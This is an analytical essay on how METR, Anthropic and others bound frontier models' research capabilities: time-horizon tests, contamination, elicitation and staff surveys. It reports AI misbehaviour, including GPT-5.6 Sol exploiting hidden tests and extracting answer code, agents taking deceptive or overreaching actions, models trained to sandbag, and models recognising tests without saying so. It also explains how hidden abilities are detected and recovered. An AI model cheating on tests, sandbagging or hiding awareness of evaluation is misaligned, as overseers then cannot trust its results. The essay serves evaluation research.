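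Recreating a program suits AI agents unusually well. The original program defines what the new one should do, so an agent doesn't have to decide what is worth building, and it can find its mistakes by comparing the two programs' behaviour. Success on MirrorCode therefore doesn't show that a model could run a research project of the same length, though it does show that evaluators can't treat a 16-hour horizon as the limit for every kind of software work. If part of AI research consists of reproducing known systems, a model may be able to do weeks of that part on its own.

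METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed whether AI agents inside four companies could start operating without permission. Alongside its benchmarks, METR set eight open-ended challenges to test agents on less tidy work, ranging from hacking METR's own infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight. From these results and other evidence, including information from the companies, METR concluded that agents could complete projects that would take an expert days or weeks where progress is easy to check, such as recreating software, finding security flaws and optimisation. Agents did significantly worse on challenges that called for strategic judgement, stealth or anticipating an opponent.

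Eight challenges are too few to estimate a success rate for open-ended work as a whole, but they show how models go wrong. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model passed some that no public model had solved. METR could not get an upper bound from these tasks. On a separate open-ended research task, however, the model chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. METR judged that Mythos 5 was likely unable to automate multi-week research projects fully and reliably.

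By the time METR (2026) tested Mythos 5.1, it was using a task called Sunlight, in which an agent carries out open-ended research and writes a report. METR had changed its mix of tests because the harder software tasks alone no longer showed the limits of what models could do.

### The judgement tasks of November 2026

METR's November update added tasks that test judgement directly. In one, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers rated the designs. In another, models scored philosophical arguments. Both skills are relevant to automating AI research, which requires deciding which experiments are worth running and whether an argument is sound before there are any results to check.

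The models were worse than people at scoring the arguments, according to Newsroom America's summary of a report by MIT Technology Review. METR had already used related material in its September tests of Claude Opus 5.5, which included Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, a conceptual reasoning dataset that draws on a collection of rated arguments (METR, 2026).

The Newsroom America article says that METR employees considered "not one" of the AI-designed evaluations useful. It also says that newer models such as Opus 5.5 reach "borderline above the bar" on the evaluation-design task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These statements would conflict if the bar meant being useful to METR, but they are compatible if a design can meet a minimum standard of quality without being one that METR would use.

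The wording affects how reassuring the result sounds. "Not one" suggests that models lack an ability, while "borderline" suggests that they are about to acquire it. Kinniment and colleagues report that models are also improving on hard-to-score tasks, which favours the second reading. The Newsroom America headline that gains "lag on judgment" can also be true, because it is about the level models have reached, not the trend.

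The strength of the evidence from the zero score also depends on how many designs METR rated. Ten failures in ten designs would still be compatible with a true success rate of 26%, by the same calculation that gives 14% for twenty failures. The score also depends on the raters' standards. An experienced evaluator may find most human proposals useless too, so the rating needs to be compared with ratings of people who tried the same task. Matt Putz, who worked on the update, expects trends on tasks like these to remain hard to establish.

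For now, weak judgement is one of the better reasons to think that models can't replace researchers completely. Claude Mythos 5.2 was a substantial step above its predecessor, Fable 5.1, on checkable tasks, but METR (2026) thought it unlikely, with some uncertainty, that the model could fully automate AI research. Weak judgement is little evidence about whether a model can speed research up, because a few people with good judgement could choose the experiments and leave thousands of hours of coding to the model. A model can meet Anthropic's threshold by fully substituting for the company's researchers or by doubling the rate of progress, and poor judgement helps to rule out the first much more than the second.

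### Solutions in the training data

Contamination happens when a model has seen a task or its solution during training. The model may then pass from memory instead of skill, which makes it look more capable than it is. Witkin notes that 64 of the tasks in HCAST, about 34%, have public solutions. METR used only some of HCAST in its 2025 study, so Witkin traced 35 of the 46 task families it used. Eleven of the 35 contained tasks with public solutions, and ten more contained tasks that were public but whose solutions weren't.

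Witkin treats public solutions as almost certainly in the training data. That is plausible, but a model doesn't memorise everything it sees, and remembering the general approach may help only a little with an eight-hour task. A better test is to compare results with and without the public tasks. When METR did this, Opus 4.6's time horizon fell sharply, but most models' horizons barely changed. If contamination were on the scale Witkin describes, removing the public tasks should have lowered the other models' horizons more.

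Private tasks can leak too, because an evaluator has to send them to a model that often runs on somebody else's computers. When METR tests open-source models, it looks for a provider that doesn't retain data, which it requires for its private tasks. Once a task has leaked, an evaluator can't learn much from a pass. A failure is if anything more convincing, because the model failed even though the leak may have helped it.

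### How evaluators detect and score cheating

A model that hasn't seen the solution beforehand can also pass without doing the work. In a June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) counted both exploits and disallowed strategies as cheating. In one task, the model put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with its standard scaffold.

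METR uses language models and keyword searches to flag runs that may involve cheating, and its staff flag others by hand. Several people then review the flagged runs and decide on the final scores. If they miss a cheat, it counts as a success and the horizon comes out too long, while rejecting a legitimate solution makes the horizon too short, which is worse for an upper bound.

METR believes that the scaffold's prompts and the exact wording of the task instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so a cheating rate measured on one task suite may not hold on another.

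METR normally counts cheating as failure. A simplified example shows why the choice matters. Suppose a model makes ten runs at 16-hour tasks, with four honest successes, three failures and three cheats, and that its success curve has the slope of 0.6 per doubling used in the previous section. The 50% horizon depends on the odds of success:

horizon = 16 × 2^(ln(successes / failures) / 0.6)

Counting the cheats as failures gives odds of 4 to 6 and a horizon of about 10 hours. Counting them as successes gives odds of 7 to 3 and about 43 hours. The results for GPT-5.6 Sol varied even more:

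| Treatment of cheating runs | Ten-run example | GPT-5.6 Sol | 95% interval for GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 10 hours | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 22 hours | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | 43 hours | more than 270 hours | none reported |

None of these treatments is quite right for an upper bound. Counting a cheat as a failure assumes that the model couldn't have done the task honestly, and Opus 4.6's honest reruns on BrowseComp show that this assumption can be badly wrong. Leaving out the cheating runs assumes that a model cheats equally often on tasks it could and couldn't do honestly. It also discards data where it matters most to the estimate, and for GPT-5.6 Sol it left several informative long tasks with no data. Counting cheats as successes is cautious, but it can produce an estimate far outside the range the tasks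 cover.

Closing the loophole and rerunning the task is better, because the new run shows whether the model can do the work. But this takes time, and a model that has found one loophole may find another. The problem is also likely to be worst on long tasks. In its Frontier Risk Report, METR found that agents given hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete them or appear to complete them.

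METR did not consider any of its three numbers for GPT-5.6 Sol a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold. It based this conclusion on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend, which suggested that the model was not significantly beyond the best existing ones. The upper bound therefore came mostly from the assumption that this model had not jumped far ahead of the others. That assumption is usually reasonable, but METR could no longer check it with the time-horizon test.

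### When scores are too low

Flaws in the test cause some failures. The instructions may leave out something essential, the environment may crash, or the scoring software may reject a correct answer because of its format. Lee notes that about 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions, contain errors. The best models have scored between 88% and 93% since 2024, and a model could score much above 93% only by cheating.

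A few broken tasks hardly matter when models fail most of a suite, but they matter much more near saturation, when an evaluator relies on a handful of failures to set the upper limit. In the previous section's example, a model that passed three of five 16-hour tasks had a horizon of about 26 hours. If one of its two failures was on a task that nobody could pass, the fair result is three out of four and the horizon is about 57 hours, so the broken task cut the estimate by more than half.

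The problem is even worse at high success rates. According to the METR note, if 2% of a suite's tasks were broken, every model's 99% horizon would come out as zero, however capable the model was. Measuring that horizon properly would take around 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of task lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them broken. So evaluators can't yet use a task suite to show that a model's own limitations, rather than broken tasks, keep it below 99% reliability on long tasks.

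Evaluators have to read failed runs as closely as suspicious passes to find these faults. METR checks whether the model had enough tokens to finish, and it restarts runs when its infrastructure breaks. Evaluators may be tempted to stop there, because failure on a hard task seems normal.

A model's time horizon depends on whose completion times the evaluator uses. METR times newcomers to the code, which makes horizons longer. If an evaluator timed the code's maintainers instead, the model's horizon would be shorter, and someone who wanted to know whether the model could replace a new contractor would underestimate it. An evaluator therefore has to choose a comparison group that matches the threshold. For Anthropic's threshold, that group is the company's own researchers, whose time is expensive and whose work is often secret.

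### The critics' case against the graph

Witkin argues that METR's graph is worthless because of problems with how long its tasks were recorded as taking humans. The 2025 study had 286 successful timings across its 97 HCAST tasks, or about three per task, and METR recruited the people mainly through its staff's professional network. METR also watched 50 recordings of people doing tasks and found that on those of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent 25% to 75% of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

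Witkin also criticizes how METR paid people. It paid by the hour, so slower people earned more, and only the fastest person on each task got a speed bonus. It is doubtful that this had much effect. The bonus was the hourly rate multiplied by the task's average time, so someone earning $75 an hour on a task that averaged four hours could win $300. If three people were equally likely to win, each could expect $100 on average. Working an extra hour earned $75 but greatly reduced the chance of winning the bonus, so the incentives roughly cancelled out.

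Supporters of the graph often answer that if every timing is too long by the same factor, the growth rate stays the same. Witkin replies that the errors probably vary with task length. A specialist can't do a two-minute task much faster than anyone else, but might do a ten-hour task in two hours. Correcting for this would reduce the times for long tasks most and make progress look slower. Time spent reading instructions inflates the times for the shortest tasks most, so correcting for it would shorten the horizons of early models and make progress look faster.

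METR gave no comment to Transformer, which published Witkin's essay, before the essay appeared. In the note responding to critics in general, one of the study's main authors concedes that many people overstate the precision of the horizons, that METR may have chosen tasks that favour models or people in ways it can't see, and that top engineers would be faster than its contractors. The author defends the long-run growth rate rather than any single horizon. The longest tasks are roughly 10,000 times as long as the shortest, so even an error that grows with task length wouldn't change the doubling time much.

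The arithmetic supports this for the long run. A factor of 10,000 is 13.3 doublings. If the longest tasks took only a fifth of their rated time and the ratings for the shortest tasks were correct, the true range would be 11 doublings, and a doubling time of 212 days would become about 257 days, which is still rapid exponential growth.

The defence is weaker for recent progress, because the rise from about one hour to 27 hours since March 2025 is only 4.75 doublings. If the longest tasks were rated five times too long relative to one-hour tasks, only about 2.4 of those doublings would be real, and the doubling time would be about 8 months instead of 4.2. Tom Cunningham, a METR researcher, raised this possibility for 2025, because the times for most of the longer tasks were estimated rather than measured.

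Witkin's conclusion that the graph contains no usable information therefore goes too far. The objections weaken claims of a recent acceleration, but they matter less when the graph is used as an upper bound. Slow contractors, leaked solutions and tidy tasks all make a model look more capable than it would be at work, so a developer that used the measured horizon without adjusting it would err on the side of caution. The developer would be more likely to underestimate the model by correcting too much for these errors, for example by dividing a 27-hour horizon by 18 because METR's maintainers were 18 times faster on a handful of tasks.

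## Elicitation: how far a test falls short of a model's best

A test score records what a model did with one prompt, one scaffold and one budget. A better combination can produce a higher score, so every score is at first a lower bound on what the model can do. It starts to work as an upper bound only when people have tried hard to raise it and run out of ways to do so.

A test of OpenAI's o1-preview, which METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* dates to September 12, 2024, shows how large the shortfall can be. At first the model did worse than GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. After METR's staff spent four days improving the scaffold, o1-preview matched the best public model of the time. A tester with only a weekend would have reported that it was less capable than GPT-4o.

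Evaluators can convert a shortfall like this into months. By METR's latest estimate, time horizons double about every 3.6 months, so a test that measures only half of a model's true horizon gives the same result as a perfect test of a model about 3.6 months older. If the test measures only a quarter, the equivalent model is more than seven months older.

### Prompts, scaffolds and tools

Rewriting the prompt is the easiest way to raise a score, since anyone who can use a model can do it, but the results are erratic. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a team that tried worked examples and 16 system prompts (instructions placed before the user's question) on several models. One model gained 8 percentage points on a set of hacking challenges. But unrelated text also raised some models' scores (the prompts included Bible verses), and different models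 responded to different prompts, so a prompt that works well on one model may do little for another. The team also struggled to run enough repeats to tell real gains from chance.

A new scaffold can have a much larger effect. When Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4.6 to speed up a kernel, the model's best speedup was 190-fold with the standard scaffold and 427-fold with an experimental one. Anthropic estimates that a 200-fold speedup takes an expert about 8 hours and a 300-fold speedup about 40 hours. By that estimate, the experimental scaffold raised the model's best result from just under a working day for an expert to more than a working week. Outside evaluators can write their own scaffolds, but they can't use one that the developer keeps private.

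METR's comparisons have found much smaller gains. METR (2026) compared its two scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe, with Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents that Anthropic and OpenAI sell. ReAct is a simple loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. In Triframe, one copy of the model gives advice before each step, several copies propose actions and several more rate the proposals. The scaffold then carries out the highest-rated action.

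With Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code gave a longer time horizon than ReAct in 50.7% of bootstrap samples, about what chance would produce. With GPT-5, Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5% of samples, though this difference wasn't statistically significant either. In an earlier test of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR measured a horizon below an hour with Codex and 2 hours 42 minutes with its own scaffold. The two sets of tasks differed slightly.

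One explanation is that companies design these products for people who check in on the work. GPT-5 ended many Codex runs by offering to save its changes for a user who didn't exist. In Claude Code, Opus 4.5 once made a four-step plan, found at the last step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. METR thought small changes, such as prompting the agents not to give up early, might moderately improve results.

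The essay *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* originally argued that METR was underestimating models by ignoring Claude Code and Codex, but it now includes a correction because a reader pointed out these tests. Another commenter found the result surprising, because scores on Terminal-Bench, a different test of coding agents, seem to vary a lot with the scaffold. METR's finding may therefore hold only for its own tasks and the few models it compared.

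The finding is compatible with what happened to o1-preview. METR originally developed Triframe for that model and now considers it suited to reasoning models in general. A scaffold designed for a different kind of model can badly limit performance, but once evaluators have a suitable scaffold, switching to another may add little. Low scores are therefore most suspect when a model works differently from its predecessors.

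Missing tools can make a task impossible. METR read through failed runs by an early version of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and found that some tasks were ambiguous or required tools the agent didn't have. Excluding seven such tasks raised the model's time horizon by about 28%, from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. GPT-5's horizon rose by the same proportion, so both estimates had been too low, but the comparison between the two models didn't change. Outside evaluators can supply ordinary tools such as a web browser, but they usually can't give a model the internal code and computing clusters that a company's researchers use.

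### Attempts, tokens and teams of agents

Anthropic ran each of its automated AI research tests 30 times on Opus 4.6, and in most cases it reported the best result. On one version of a forecasting task, the model beat the human standard, which represents about eight hours of work, in only one trial. An average would have hidden this success. If a model has a 1 in 30 chance of solving a problem, it has a 64% chance of doing so at least once in 30 tries but only an 18% chance in six, the number of runs METR makes per task. Six runs are enough for METR's purpose of estimating how often models succeed, but they can easily miss a rare ability that anyone with the money for more runs could find.

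Taking the best of many results can also overstate what models can do. METR calculated the time horizon of a hypothetical agent that matched the best real agent's result on each task. It was about 10 hours, almost four times the horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR points out that this estimate relies on picking the luckiest results afterwards, including some that may have involved cheating, and that nobody could build an agent close to this one if each task allowed only one attempt. The figure is more realistic when a user can easily check the answers and retry.

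A model also needs enough tokens, the chunks of text that it reads and writes. METR first gave Opus 4.5 a budget of 8 million tokens per attempt. The model's score in Claude Code still seemed to be rising near this limit, so METR repeated the test with 32 million, but the horizon barely changed. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max also had 32 million, the most METR had ever allowed, but improved only modestly after the first 5 million.

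METR checks whether a larger token budget would help by recalculating the time horizon at each level of token use, counting any run still unfinished at that point as a failure. If the curve flattens well before the limit, raising the limit probably won't help. Extra work can even make results worse. Opus 4.6 sometimes kept going after finding a working solution and introduced bugs into the version it submitted. Outside evaluators can raise the budget as easily as developers can, although METR depends partly on the companies for free tokens.

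Several agents can also work together on one problem. On BrowseComp, the web research test, Opus 4.6 scored 83.7% as a single agent and 86.6% as a team, which means the team failed on about 18% fewer questions. Outside evaluators can also build teams of agents if they can pay for them.

Ordinary test budgets are far smaller than those of the largest known uses of AI agents. In September 2026, Live Science reported that OpenAI had used about 10,000 agents for 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. That is 880,000 agent-hours, or about a century of continuous work for one agent. If each agent had used 32 million tokens, the total would have been 320 billion. Running all 228 tasks in METR's January 2026 suite six times, at 32 million tokens per attempt, would take about 44 billion.

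A curve that flattens at 5 million tokens for one agent, on tasks that mostly take people less than a day, doesn't show what 10,000 agents can do on a much harder problem. The mathematics run had an unusual advantage because software could check the proof. Software can also check results in parts of AI research, such as making code faster. No outside evaluator is likely to test every new model on this scale, so only the developer can measure what such a run would achieve.

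The wording of a threshold can limit how much of this spending an upper bound has to cover. Anthropic's threshold for replacing its researchers includes a cost limit, so an extremely expensive run would not by itself meet it. The condition about doubling the pace of progress has no such limit.

### Removing refusals and training on the task

A model may score badly because it refuses to answer. Anthropic checked about 200 tasks for drops in performance during training. It found that later versions of Opus 4.6 scored poorly on three tests related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons because they often refused. A version without refusal training answered the questions and scored highly.

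If a model's weights are secret, only the developer can make such a version, but the developer can share it with outside evaluators. For the June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR (2026) access to both a "railfree" version and the final one, along with the model's raw reasoning and a guide to setting up Codex.

Fine-tuning, or further training on examples of the task, changes the model itself, which a prompt cannot do. Taylor and colleagues report that training on a single worked example raised the score of an ordinary small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, by 10 percentage points on a group of reasoning problems. Another model gained 10 points on difficult science questions. Neither model had any hidden ability, so the gains show how far a test without fine-tuning ordinarily falls short. Both are far weaker than today's best models, which may gain less because their developers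 have already trained them heavily on similar problems.

Fine-tuning can also make a score too high. When Taylor and colleagues trained models on one game of noughts and crosses, most reached almost 100%. The opponent always responded in the same way, so the models could win by repeating the moves from that game. To avoid this, evaluators have to test a fine-tuned model on problems whose solutions its training examples don't reveal.

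Developers can fine-tune any of their own models, but outsiders need the developer's permission unless the model's weights are public. The access that METR lists for GPT-5.6 Sol does not include training it.

### Models trained to hide an ability

So far we have assumed that the model is doing its best. If it were sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming, its scores could level off just as they do at a real limit, and the upper bound would be too low.

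To find out whether evaluators could recover a hidden ability, researchers have trained models to conceal skills they are known to have. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) describes doing this with two sets of training examples. The first set gives each problem with a weak model's answer, and the second gives the same problem with a password before and after it and a strong model's answer. The model learns to answer well only when it sees the password. The researchers added a wrong password to 80% of the weak examples so that the model wouldn't learn to answer well whenever it saw extra text.

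The password let the researchers reliably measure the hidden ability, which evaluators can never do with a real model. They could therefore check how much of that ability other methods recovered. Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations was often enough to restore it without the password.

*The Elicitation Game* (2025), by Hofstätter and colleagues, tested locked models designed to make their hidden abilities harder to recover. Prompting recovered the hidden ability on multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning worked on a coding task.

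In both of these studies, the researchers knew which models were hiding something. Taylor and colleagues describe an auditing game in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, withheld this information from the testers. A red team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, and a blue team had to work out which ones did. The red team also gave some models odd but harmless habits to mislead the blue team.

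The blue team had 160 person-hours for the first phase, when it could read the models' answers, change their prompts and examine their internal activity. In the second phase it had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. This is how likely it thought each model was to be sandbagging:

| Model | What it really was | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baobab | Harmless, overuses double negatives | 92% | 92% |
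| Cedar | Sandbagging on many kinds of task | 25% | 96% |
| Maple | Harmless, sometimes switches languages | 91% | 49% |
| Oak | Sandbagging on hacking challenges only | 93% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless, a small model padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

To win, the blue team had to put the chance of sandbagging at 90% or more for the sandbagging models and 50% or less for the harmless ones, so it probably exaggerated its confidence. But it classified only one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. The team was almost certain that Yew was sandbagging, although Yew was a copy of the model it was using as a trustworthy comparison. In the first phase it also concluded that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar".

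Reading Cedar's answers had not helped, because the red team had trained the model to imitate a real weaker model, so its mistakes looked genuine. Prompting raised Cedar's scores less than it raised those of some harmless models. The best evidence in the first phase came from probes, which measure patterns of internal activity associated with deception. The probes gave high readings for Cedar on many tasks, but Baobab's double negatives also produced high readings, and the blue team didn't trust the probes enough to rely on them.

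Training on one correct example worked much better. It always raised Cedar's score above the level that the password unlocked. The blue team had no time to try it on the hacking challenges, but the researchers later found that it would have raised Oak's score by about 35 percentage points. The password raised that score by only 13 points, so most of the gain was probably new learning or ordinary improvement. Training a model not to refuse requests recovered nothing from either sandbagging model, and training on one task to improve another could miss a model that sandbagged selectively.

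The blue team still lost because harmless models also improved with training, and it couldn't tell their gains from those of sandbagging models. An evaluator who only needs an upper bound doesn't have to make that distinction. If a model scores 40% before training and 60% afterwards, the evaluator can use 60% whether or not the model was sandbagging, provided that it hadn't simply memorised the example.

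These results may make recovery look easier than it would be in practice. Taylor and colleagues warn that a hidden ability may be easier to recover from password-locked models than from models that underperform for reasons of their own. They tested only ten models across a trial game and the final game, with a single blue team and tasks that had clear right answers. The method also requires a correct example to train on. A stronger model provided this in the game, but no stronger model exists for a developer's newest system. People would have to write the examples, which is manageable for exam questions but very expensive for a month-long research project.

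### Checks on real models

Evaluators of the leading models have relied mostly on lighter checks. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in the summer of 2025, it used AI to review the model's written reasoning. The review helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be deliberately underperforming, and revealed many cases of cheating.

An experiment by METR supports this approach. Researchers gave models clues to questions the models couldn't otherwise answer. When a model had to reason in writing to use a clue, an automated monitor could almost always tell from the reasoning that it had used one. Failing on purpose may take much less reasoning than using a complicated clue, so the experiment is stronger evidence that monitors can catch elaborate plans than that they can catch simple ones.

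METR also gave OpenAI an "assurance checklist", a set of questions about matters that outsiders can't test. OpenAI's answers increased METR's confidence that the results for GPT-5 weren't misleading. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a few months later, METR published a summary of the answers. OpenAI stated that:

- it had not artificially suppressed the relevant abilities
- it had not directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning
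- the abilities METR measured fitted the trend expected from the increase in effective training compute
- it knew of no evidence that contradicted METR's main results
- it had shared any elicitation techniques or internal tools known to improve performance drastically
- it did not rely on the model for critical safety or evaluation work, or let it perform security-critical functions without some human oversight

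The answer about training compute is especially useful because it allows a check that doesn't depend on the model's cooperation. A model that sandbagged on everything would perform worse than expected from its training compute. But METR did not verify any of the answers, and OpenAI could only report what it knew.

METR also examined the reasoning in 81 of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's transcripts. An automated monitor flagged seven for possible sandbagging, but human reviewers judged all seven to be false alarms. In an earlier trial, the monitor had caught 79% of artificial examples. Only 31 of the transcripts came from the kind of research tasks METR uses to measure ability. If those 31 were independent, finding no sandbagging in them would still be compatible with a rate of up to about 12% in such runs. METR called its evidence weak and said it was less confident than it would like to be.

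Anthropic's check of Opus 4.6 used a larger sample of 1,000 transcripts, drawn at random from its tests of dangerous abilities. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded them for refusals, deliberate mistakes and unhelpfulness. A researcher reviewed every assessment in which the grader reported any sign of sandbagging or anything fairly concerning, and found no explicit sandbagging. If the grader were perfect, this would mean with 95% confidence that less than about 0.3% of transcripts contain explicit sandbagging. But if the sample were spread evenly over 200 tasks, it would include only five transcripts from each, so it could miss occasional sandbagging on one important task.

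As a second check, Anthropic looked for drops in performance during training, since a model that learned to sandbag partway through might start doing worse. Eight of the roughly 200 tasks showed a clear drop. Refusals caused three of the drops. Two others were on AI research tests on which every version scored well, and one was on a cybersecurity test, where a quirk of the model explained the change. Anthropic couldn't fully explain the remaining two but thought they were probably harmless variation. This method would miss a model that had underperformed by the same amount throughout training.

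Anthropic acknowledged that subtle sandbagging could easily escape these checks if the model never mentioned it, but thought current models were unlikely to sandbag consistently without sometimes revealing their intentions. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, doubts that this will stay true and suggests that the best defence is to compare related abilities. If a model is excellent at harmless biology but strangely poor at dangerous biology, evaluators should ask why. This comparison would work better against a model like Oak than one like Cedar, whose scores were low on many tasks at once.

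### What evaluation awareness does to these checks

A model can't sandbag only on tests unless it can tell them from ordinary use. METR expects that models can easily recognise its tasks as tests. Such evaluation awareness removes one reason to be confident that a model isn't sandbagging, though the model may still try its hardest.

Evaluators used to learn whether models knew they were being tested mainly from what the models wrote. Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested less often than Opus 4.5 did, but further analysis suggested that it could often distinguish tests from real use without saying so. According to the trade publication Forkast, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, said of GPT-5.6 Sol that less talk of being tested could mean either less awareness or awareness that is harder for evaluators to see. GPT-5.6 Sol also thought more often than its predecessor about how its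 work would be graded, when both did the same amount of reasoning.

Anthropic tried to deal with this in Opus 4.6 by finding how the model's internal activity differed between prompts that described a test and prompts that described ordinary use, then suppressing that difference. Scores on two sets of practical biology questions didn't change significantly, which is some evidence that the model wasn't holding back. But on a separate test about blackmail, the same approach nearly eliminated written mentions of being tested while leaving a fairly high rate of unspoken awareness. The unchanged biology scores would be stronger evidence if the suppression were complete.

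Limited time makes the problem worse. The UK AI Security Institute had access to an early version of Opus 4.6 for three working days, less time than METR spent improving its scaffold for o1-preview. Apollo Research didn't reach a formal assessment of the same model in the time it had, because it saw so much evaluation awareness.

METR is considering probes and monitors that detect when a model is thinking about being tested, as well as more realistic simulations, though it isn't sure simulations can be made realistic enough. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour fairly openly. It finds this somewhat reassuring because, it argues, OpenAI would probably have noticed more serious problems too. If a future model misbehaved much less, METR might become more worried, because the model might have learned to avoid detection. Evaluators would then need to support a clean result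 with evidence about how the developer trained the model.

### Margins for later improvement

Even a thorough test measures only the methods and models available at the time. In November 2025, METR therefore tried to put an upper bound on what OpenAI's models would be able to do six months later. Its calculation had three steps:

1. Use a bootstrap to produce many plausible pairs of values, each consisting of a current time horizon for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and a growth rate for OpenAI's models.
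2. Extend each pair into the future, starting 60 days before the test in case OpenAI had already been using an equally capable model internally.
3. For each future date, take the value that 97.5% of the projections fall below.

The result for April 2026 was 13 hours 25 minutes. Most other reasonable calculations gave less than 20 hours, so METR used 20 hours as its upper bound. It judged that models at that level were unlikely to speed up AI research more than tenfold, because they would still fail too many day-long tasks and would probably do worse in real work.

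The limit seems to have held, though not comfortably. METR's standard estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 was about 11.3 hours, but the interval extended to 40 hours. METR's projection covered only OpenAI's models and assumed no major breakthrough or unusually large increase in computing power. A developer with a new training method would need a wider margin, and would know about the method before outsiders did.

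Anthropic allowed for better scaffolds in another way, by asking its staff whether three months of improvements could let Opus 4.6 replace an entry-level researcher. The kernel result shows how much a single new scaffold can add.

The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. It asks companies that sign its safety chapter to use state-of-the-art elicitation and to minimise the risk that a model is sandbagging. The methods it mentions include fine-tuning, better prompts and adjustments to computing budgets, scaffolds and tools. Tests should also match how people are expected to use the model and, where relevant, the skills of those who might misuse it. When companies decide whether a risk is acceptable, they have to include a safety margin for under-elicitation and for improvements after the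 test, but they choose the size of that margin.

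## Surveys of developers' own staff

Anthropic surveyed its staff on whether three months of improvements could let Opus 4.6 replace an entry-level researcher. Employees see the model work on long, untidy projects that no task suite includes, and they use internal code and tools that outside evaluators don't have. But their answers are opinions, and they work for the company that wants to release the model.

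### How the survey became the main evidence

Anthropic introduced its survey with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Four members of its technical staff each spent more than two hours trying the model on their own AI research. They took notes and estimated how much more productive it made them. When asked, none thought it could completely automate the job of a junior machine learning researcher.

Anthropic had decided that the survey would count towards ruling out the entry-level research threshold if fewer than half of the participants said that the model completely automates a junior researcher and the median estimate of the productivity boost was below 3×. This rule is lenient for an upper bound. Eight of the 18 participants could say yes and the first condition would still be met, although one genuine success would be enough to show the ability.

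The survey mattered little at first, because results from Anthropic's task suites supported the same conclusion by a wide margin. The company based its second suite of AI research tasks on training materials and scaled-down versions of its researchers' past projects, and it treated a score below 0.6 as ruling out the threshold. Opus 4 scored 0.355. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, scored 0.514, and Anthropic cited this result alongside a survey of seven researchers.

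Two months later, Opus 4.5 scored 0.604, and the survey began to matter. Anthropic recruited 18 participants, mainly from the 30 employees who used Claude Code the most. None of them thought the model had crossed the threshold, although two called it a near-complete replacement for an entry-level researcher, with caveats. The rule used the median estimate of the productivity boost, which was 100%, or twice normal output. The mean was 220%, or 3.2 times normal output, which would have exceeded the 3× limit.

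By February 2026, Anthropic considered most of its automated tests useless for ruling out that a model had reached the threshold. Opus 4.6 had passed the cut-offs on most of the first suite and scored 0.612 on the second. The company wrote that its determination "rests primarily on an internal survey of Anthropic staff". It had argued since the first survey that measuring a model's effects inside the company might be cheaper and more accurate than building a representative set of tasks.

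| Model | Staff asked | Question about an entry-level researcher | Answers | Self-reported uplift | Rule for ruling out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 4 | Can the model completely automate the job? | 0 yes | Not reported | Under half say yes, and median boost below 3× |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | 7 | Same | 0 yes | 15% to about 100% | Same |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 18 | Same | 0 yes | Median 100%, mean 220% | Same |
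| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 16 | Could it become a drop-in replacement within three months? | 5 yes at first; after follow-up, 15 no and 1 without a direct answer | Median 100%, mean 152% | None set in advance |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 18 | Is it a drop-in replacement already, or could it be within three months? | 1 already, 4 a 50% chance | Geometric mean about 4× | None stated |

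In February 2026, Anthropic changed its survey question in a way that made it easier to say yes. Until then, it had asked what the model could already do. For Opus 4.6, it asked whether there was a more than 50% chance that better scaffolding and tools would make the model a drop-in replacement within three months. The new question suits an upper bound better because it allows for later improvement. But because the question changed, the rise in yes answers from none of 18 to five of 16 is weak evidence of how much the model itself had improved.

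### The answers about Opus 4.6

Eleven of the 16 participants thought three months of work was unlikely to turn Opus 4.6 into a replacement for an entry-level researcher in their field. Three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do the job.

Several of these last five had given other answers that seemed to conflict with this one. For example, some doubted that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help, or said that it hardly sped up their own work. Anthropic contacted all five and reported that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection. It gave the final result as 0 of 16.

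One of the five did not directly answer the question when asked again. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different" and counted the missing answer as a no. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the accurate result is that 15 people put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one did not directly answer.

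This time Anthropic also surveyed people from general research channels and from infrastructure and maintenance roles, rather than only heavy users. It reasoned that the heaviest users may have work that is unusually easy to automate, but acknowledged that people who use a model less know less about what it can do.

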